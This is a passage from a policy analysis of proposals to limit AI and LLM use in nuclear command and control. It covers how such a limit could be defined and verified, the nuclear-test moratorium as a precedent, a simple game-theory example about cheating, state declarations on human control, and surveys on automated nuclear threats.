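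The people who design a system and write its procedures may already have made part of the decision. Kahn and colleagues point out that even unbiased personnel can follow bad advice if they are ordered to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. They think early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Likewise, whoever sets the cut-off for an early-warning alarm decides how often a leader will face a false one.

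Doubts may also fail to reach the leader. Pogrebna and Paul's participants described hierarchies where staff do not challenge a senior person, and discussions where the most confident speaker had more influence than the data. Involving more people in the decision would not help much if they all deferred to the same general or had all read the same AI summary.

Human approval is a stronger safeguard when officers can see the original sensor data, know the conditions in which the AI tends to fail and have time to use that knowledge. The cadets' results suggest that some people can learn to trust a well-tested system more than a poorly tested one. That helps them decide how much to trust a system overall, but it doesn't help them tell whether a particular alarm is false.

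## Whether a limit can be defined, checked and agreed

A government that accepts everything Saltini says about the models could still refuse a moratorium because it doubts that anyone could define which systems the pause covers, that it could tell whether a rival was complying, or that the rival would sign. The same doubts apply to risk thresholds, though not to the same degree.

### Where nuclear command ends

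Both 2023 proposals cover only NC3, although systems outside it can also affect nuclear decisions. In the 2025 brief, Saltini suggests that even software for verifying arms control agreements could do so by making a rival look as if it had broken a treaty.

What counts as NC3 also differs between countries, since states design it around their own forces and doctrines and keep most of the details secret. Two governments could sign the same text and exempt different systems. In the United States, the boundary may be getting harder to identify. Kimball notes that in October 2024 the commander of American nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". As conventional and nuclear forces share more sensors and data links, fewer systems belong clearly to one or the other.

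In a borderline case, an LLM might read several hundred intelligence reports each night and write two pages on a rival's forces, which a warning officer reads before going on duty. If the summary includes a false claim that the rival has raised its alert level, the officer will be more inclined to believe a doubtful satellite alarm an hour later. The LLM could run on an intelligence agency's network or on the warning centre's own computers.

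| Limit | LLM at the intelligence agency | LLM at the warning centre |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 moratorium: neural networks in critical NC3 systems | Not covered | Covered if the summary tool counts as "critical" |
| November 2023 moratorium: high-risk models in the riskiest areas of NC3 | Not covered | Covered if assessors rate summarising as high-impact |
| 2025 thresholds: systems within and adjacent to NC3 | Covered, but the threshold decides whether the state may use it | The same |
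| Pledge that a person decides on any launch | Not covered | Not covered |

The officer reads the same two pages wherever the LLM runs, so a government could get around either moratorium by moving a server, without making anyone safer.

Even the tool inside the warning centre is hard to classify under the November version, because Saltini's framework does not mention summaries. Assessors could rate a summary that reports unusual activity at a missile base as either moderate or high in impact.

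The thresholds handle this case best, but "adjacent" has no outer limit. A president's understanding of a crisis also comes from diplomats, allies and newspapers, any of which may have used an LLM. Assessors would need a cutoff, but Saltini does not give one.

Governments could avoid much of this difficulty by defining the limit by what reaches the officer, wherever the software runs. For example, they might agree that nobody may put text from a generative model into a warning report or a leader's briefing until a named person has checked each statement against the original reports. This rule would cover the LLM in both places. It would not cover an analyst who reads an AI summary and then writes a separate paper, and the checking would take time. But staff could follow it without first deciding what belongs to NC3.

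A limit can also be worth having before governments have settled every case. An LLM inside NC3 that proposes responses to an attack falls under both moratoriums and would be an obvious candidate for exclusion under the thresholds. Governments could start there and keep a list of harder cases to revise as they learn more. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also disagreed about where to draw the line, because some governments wanted to keep very small tests. They prohibited every nuclear explosion but allowed subcritical experiments, in which the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction.

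### The nuclear-test moratorium as a precedent

In the July 2023 commentary, Saltini cites the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which began in 1992, as a precedent. She says the pause let officials rethink their practices, shifted attention to subcritical tests and computer simulations, and made it easier for the United States to support the test-ban treaty.

The order of events supports the comparison. The United States stopped testing four years before the treaty opened for signature, so it did not wait for the treaty's International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors. The restraint has also lasted even though the treaty is not in force. Nine states whose ratification it needs, including China, Russia and the United States, have not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. The association warns that this inaction,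 together with President Trump's threat to resume testing, puts the norm against testing at risk.

In 1992, however, Washington could already detect most foreign tests. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away, and it may leak radioactive gases. Other governments knew that France resumed testing in 1995 and that China continued until 1996. Installing a neural network in a warning centre produces no such signal, and technicians could also remove the model before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

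Breaches of an AI moratorium would be harder to detect than the smallest nuclear explosions, which countries still argue about after decades of work on sensors. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference criticised China over an alleged prohibited nuclear test in 2020. China said that it honours its testing moratorium. Britain, France and the United States then called for better means of detecting "tests of any yield".

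Inspectors would need access to a warning centre's computers and the data it receives from outside, and some assurance that nothing changed after they left. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider the related problem of confirming that a state has automated its nuclear launch. They think governments are very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The same fear would keep foreign inspectors away from a warning system. Saltini writes in the 2025 brief that there is no simple way to verify even a promise that people have the final say.

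If a state did admit inspectors, they could check the July moratorium more easily than the November one, because they would only have to look for neural networks.

The two pauses also differ in what a state gives up. By 1992 the United States had conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and could use the results to improve its simulations. No armed force has comparable experience of deep learning in nuclear warning. A state could give up the technology more easily because its forces do not yet depend on it. But it would also know less about what it was giving up, and so could more readily imagine that a rival was gaining an advantage.

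### Restraint without inspection

A state that puts an unreliable model into its warning system endangers itself first, because the model might give a false warning of attack. It therefore has reason to refuse the model even without proof that its rival is showing the same restraint. This is the best reply to the problem of verification, but it works only if the government already believes the model is unreliable. A government that expects an advantage from the model is harder to restrain.

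Some invented numbers show how likely discovery would have to be. Suppose two rivals each score 0 if neither uses the model. A government that uses it secretly gains 3. If the rival finds out, it adopts the model too, and both end up at −1 because each now faces a faster and more accident-prone adversary. If the chance of discovery is p, the government that cheats can expect:

3 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 3 − 4p.

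A government gains by cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least 75%, which is probably far more than any intelligence service could achieve against classified software. If the government loses a further 5 when exposed, through sanctions, lost trust or a breach of its own law, the expected gain falls to 3 − 9p, and a chance of discovery of about 33% is enough to deter it.

| Advantage expected from secret use | Chance of discovery needed, no penalty | Chance of discovery needed, penalty of 5 |
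|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 0 or less | 0% | 0% |

Penalties are one substitute for inspection. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a multilateral ban on automated nuclear launch, even though they think it would be extremely challenging, "if not impossible", to verify. A formal public commitment would bring heavier consequences for breaking the ban, and they want signatories to write it into domestic law as well. Persuasion is another substitute. Governments that Saltini convinces of the models' faults would expect to gain less from cheating, so a moratorium would depend less on detecting violations.

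The example assumes that the rival is complying. Suppose instead that the government suspects its rival of secretly using the model, and that being the only side without it would mean a loss of 3. Adopting the model would then cut the loss to 1, so mutual suspicion could end the moratorium even if neither side had cheated.

Declarations might reduce this suspicion a little. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders caught lying will find it harder to be believed later, and that human sources or intercepted messages may help show whether a claim is true. But Moscow and Beijing could compare an American declaration with published budgets and testimony to Congress, while Washington would have much less to compare with a Russian or Chinese one.

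Domestic law allows checking without foreign inspectors. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Members of Congress can question officials about classified systems in closed hearings. A fail-safe review, which a state can also carry out alone, could give them the facts to ask about. A rival would learn little from the hearings or the review, but both could stop a government from gradually adopting a use it had promised to avoid.

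In the commentary, Saltini also suggests that states use the pause to discuss ethical standards, rules of engagement, and methods of controlling and verifying AI in NC3. States would then work out verification during the moratorium rather than before it. That order makes sense while states give up little by pausing, as would be the case if few or none of them had LLMs in their nuclear systems. A pause without verification would be harder to sustain if the talks went on for years without a result, because better models would make cheating more attractive.

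### What governments have agreed

Governments have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons many times since 2022, but none of the agreements, declarations and votes described below restricts any type of AI model.

Commitments to human control vary in wording, which affects whether they cover the intelligence summary. In a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover the summary that a warning officer reads, but a government might say it had complied once an analyst had glanced at it.

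The United States put similar language into its political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, but removed it when it revised the declaration that November. Saltini reports that, according to unnamed American officials, new endorsing states feared the passage could seem to legitimise nuclear weapons, particularly states from the Global South and parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If the officials were right, the obstacle was a disagreement about nuclear weapons and had little to do with AI. By September 2024, 55 states had endorsed the revised declaration.

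The wording appeared again that month in the Blueprint for Action, the non-binding outcome document of a summit on military AI in Seoul. Four nuclear-armed states supported it: France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it, so it would allow the LLM's summary in either building. China has thus accepted a pledge about the decision but not the Seoul Blueprint's wording about informing it, which also covers the decision support that Saltini wants to limit. But China may have had other reasons for not signing, since the Blueprint dealt with military AI in general.

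| Statement | Nuclear-armed states behind it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | France, Pakistan, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | None of the five nuclear-weapon states | NC3 systems, including those with AI |
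| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | China, US, by the American account | Major military actions |
| Declaration by the parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | None | Nuclear weapons |

The UN General Assembly came closest to the concerns in the ELN papers. The preamble to its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), mentions hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times. In the main text, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". It therefore accepted that states may integrate AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that initiate nuclear decisions autonomously, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they apply those policies. Outsiders could compare these reports with a state's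 later behaviour, though the state could leave out whatever it considered sensitive.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. All the nuclear-weapon states either opposed it or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The analysis still describes the resolution as a platform for further talks. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026.

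In the same session, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, the United Nations reported. Four nuclear-armed states voted against it: Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, China and France neither opposed it nor abstained, but they did not support the resolution on nuclear command. They seem more willing to discuss military AI in general than to let other states make demands about their own nuclear systems. The United States objected to both resolutions and said the broader one risked leading to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

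Saltini had proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the forum for the first talks on a moratorium. In the 2023 commentary, she took hope from a 2022 draft paragraph that would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to more regular dialogue on emerging technologies. No state had objected to it, and she looked ahead to the 2026 review conference. The first draft at that conference referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and to the danger of interference with command and control. Both references were gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), although that version still called for discussion of the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts.

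The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran, so its failure is weak evidence about whether states can agree on AI. The removal of the AI language is stronger evidence, because diplomats cut it before the talks failed. The final draft would also have set up structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports, which could have covered the reports on AI risks that Saltini proposes. The next review conference is in 2031.

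The United States and China have continued to talk directly. In September 2026 their leaders agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent's remarks cover all major military actions but do not mention nuclear weapons, and a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would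 work.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

This record suggests that a pledge of human control is feasible, at least between the United States and China, but it is much weaker evidence that states would accept a moratorium. A government gives up little by promising that a person will decide on a launch if it never planned to automate the decision, whereas a pause on LLMs would deprive it of tools that some of its commanders want. Governments have not clearly refused such a pause either, because none of these texts included a limit on models. Two smaller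 tests would be whether China and Russia would accept the wording about "informing" nuclear decisions, and whether the states that already use that wording would explain what it requires when an LLM has written part of a briefing.

### Automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz give a reason a state might want to give up human control of a launch. When a leader threatens a nuclear-armed country, the other side may assume the threat is a bluff, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Programming a computer to launch under certain conditions makes the threat more credible, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer. The leader is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, leaving the other driver to decide whether to swerve.

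*Delegating Destruction* (2026) reports three surveys that tested this idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops. In one version President Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

The first survey had 800 members of the British public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin kept control. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20% compared with 10.9%). A later survey used both versions with 117 British members of Parliament. Support for backing down was nine points higher when the threat was automated, but on average the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable.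 Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer.

They describe these effects as meaningful but modest, and many respondents did not change their views. The scenario also removed a large obstacle by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have trouble proving this and would have a reason to bluff, because a false claim might bring some of the benefit without the danger of an accidental launch. The surveys therefore show a possible temptation, but not that any state is acting on it. Russia is the obvious concern because it built Perimeter and, unlike the other four nuclear-weapon states, has not publicly pledged to maintain human control. Saltini reports that Russian experts nevertheless agree that human judgement should remain central.

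A moratorium on neural networks would not remove this temptation. Perimeter handed launch authority to an officer according to fixed rules, and a state could also build a fully automatic system from rule-based software. The moratorium Saltini proposed in July 2023 would allow both, because neither needs a neural network. A pledge of human control would prohibit the fully automatic system but would allow an LLM to advise the person who decides. States that wanted to prevent both fully automatic launch and LLM advice on launch decisions would need both limits.

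A ban on automated launch might also be easier to enforce than a moratorium on models, even though inspectors could not check compliance with either. An automated system can be used for coercion only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that wanted to use one this way would have to announce that it had broken the ban. Other governments could then respond with the sanctions that Schwartz and Horowitz propose, whether or not the claim was true. A state that used an LLM to brief its warning officers would have no such reason to disclose it.
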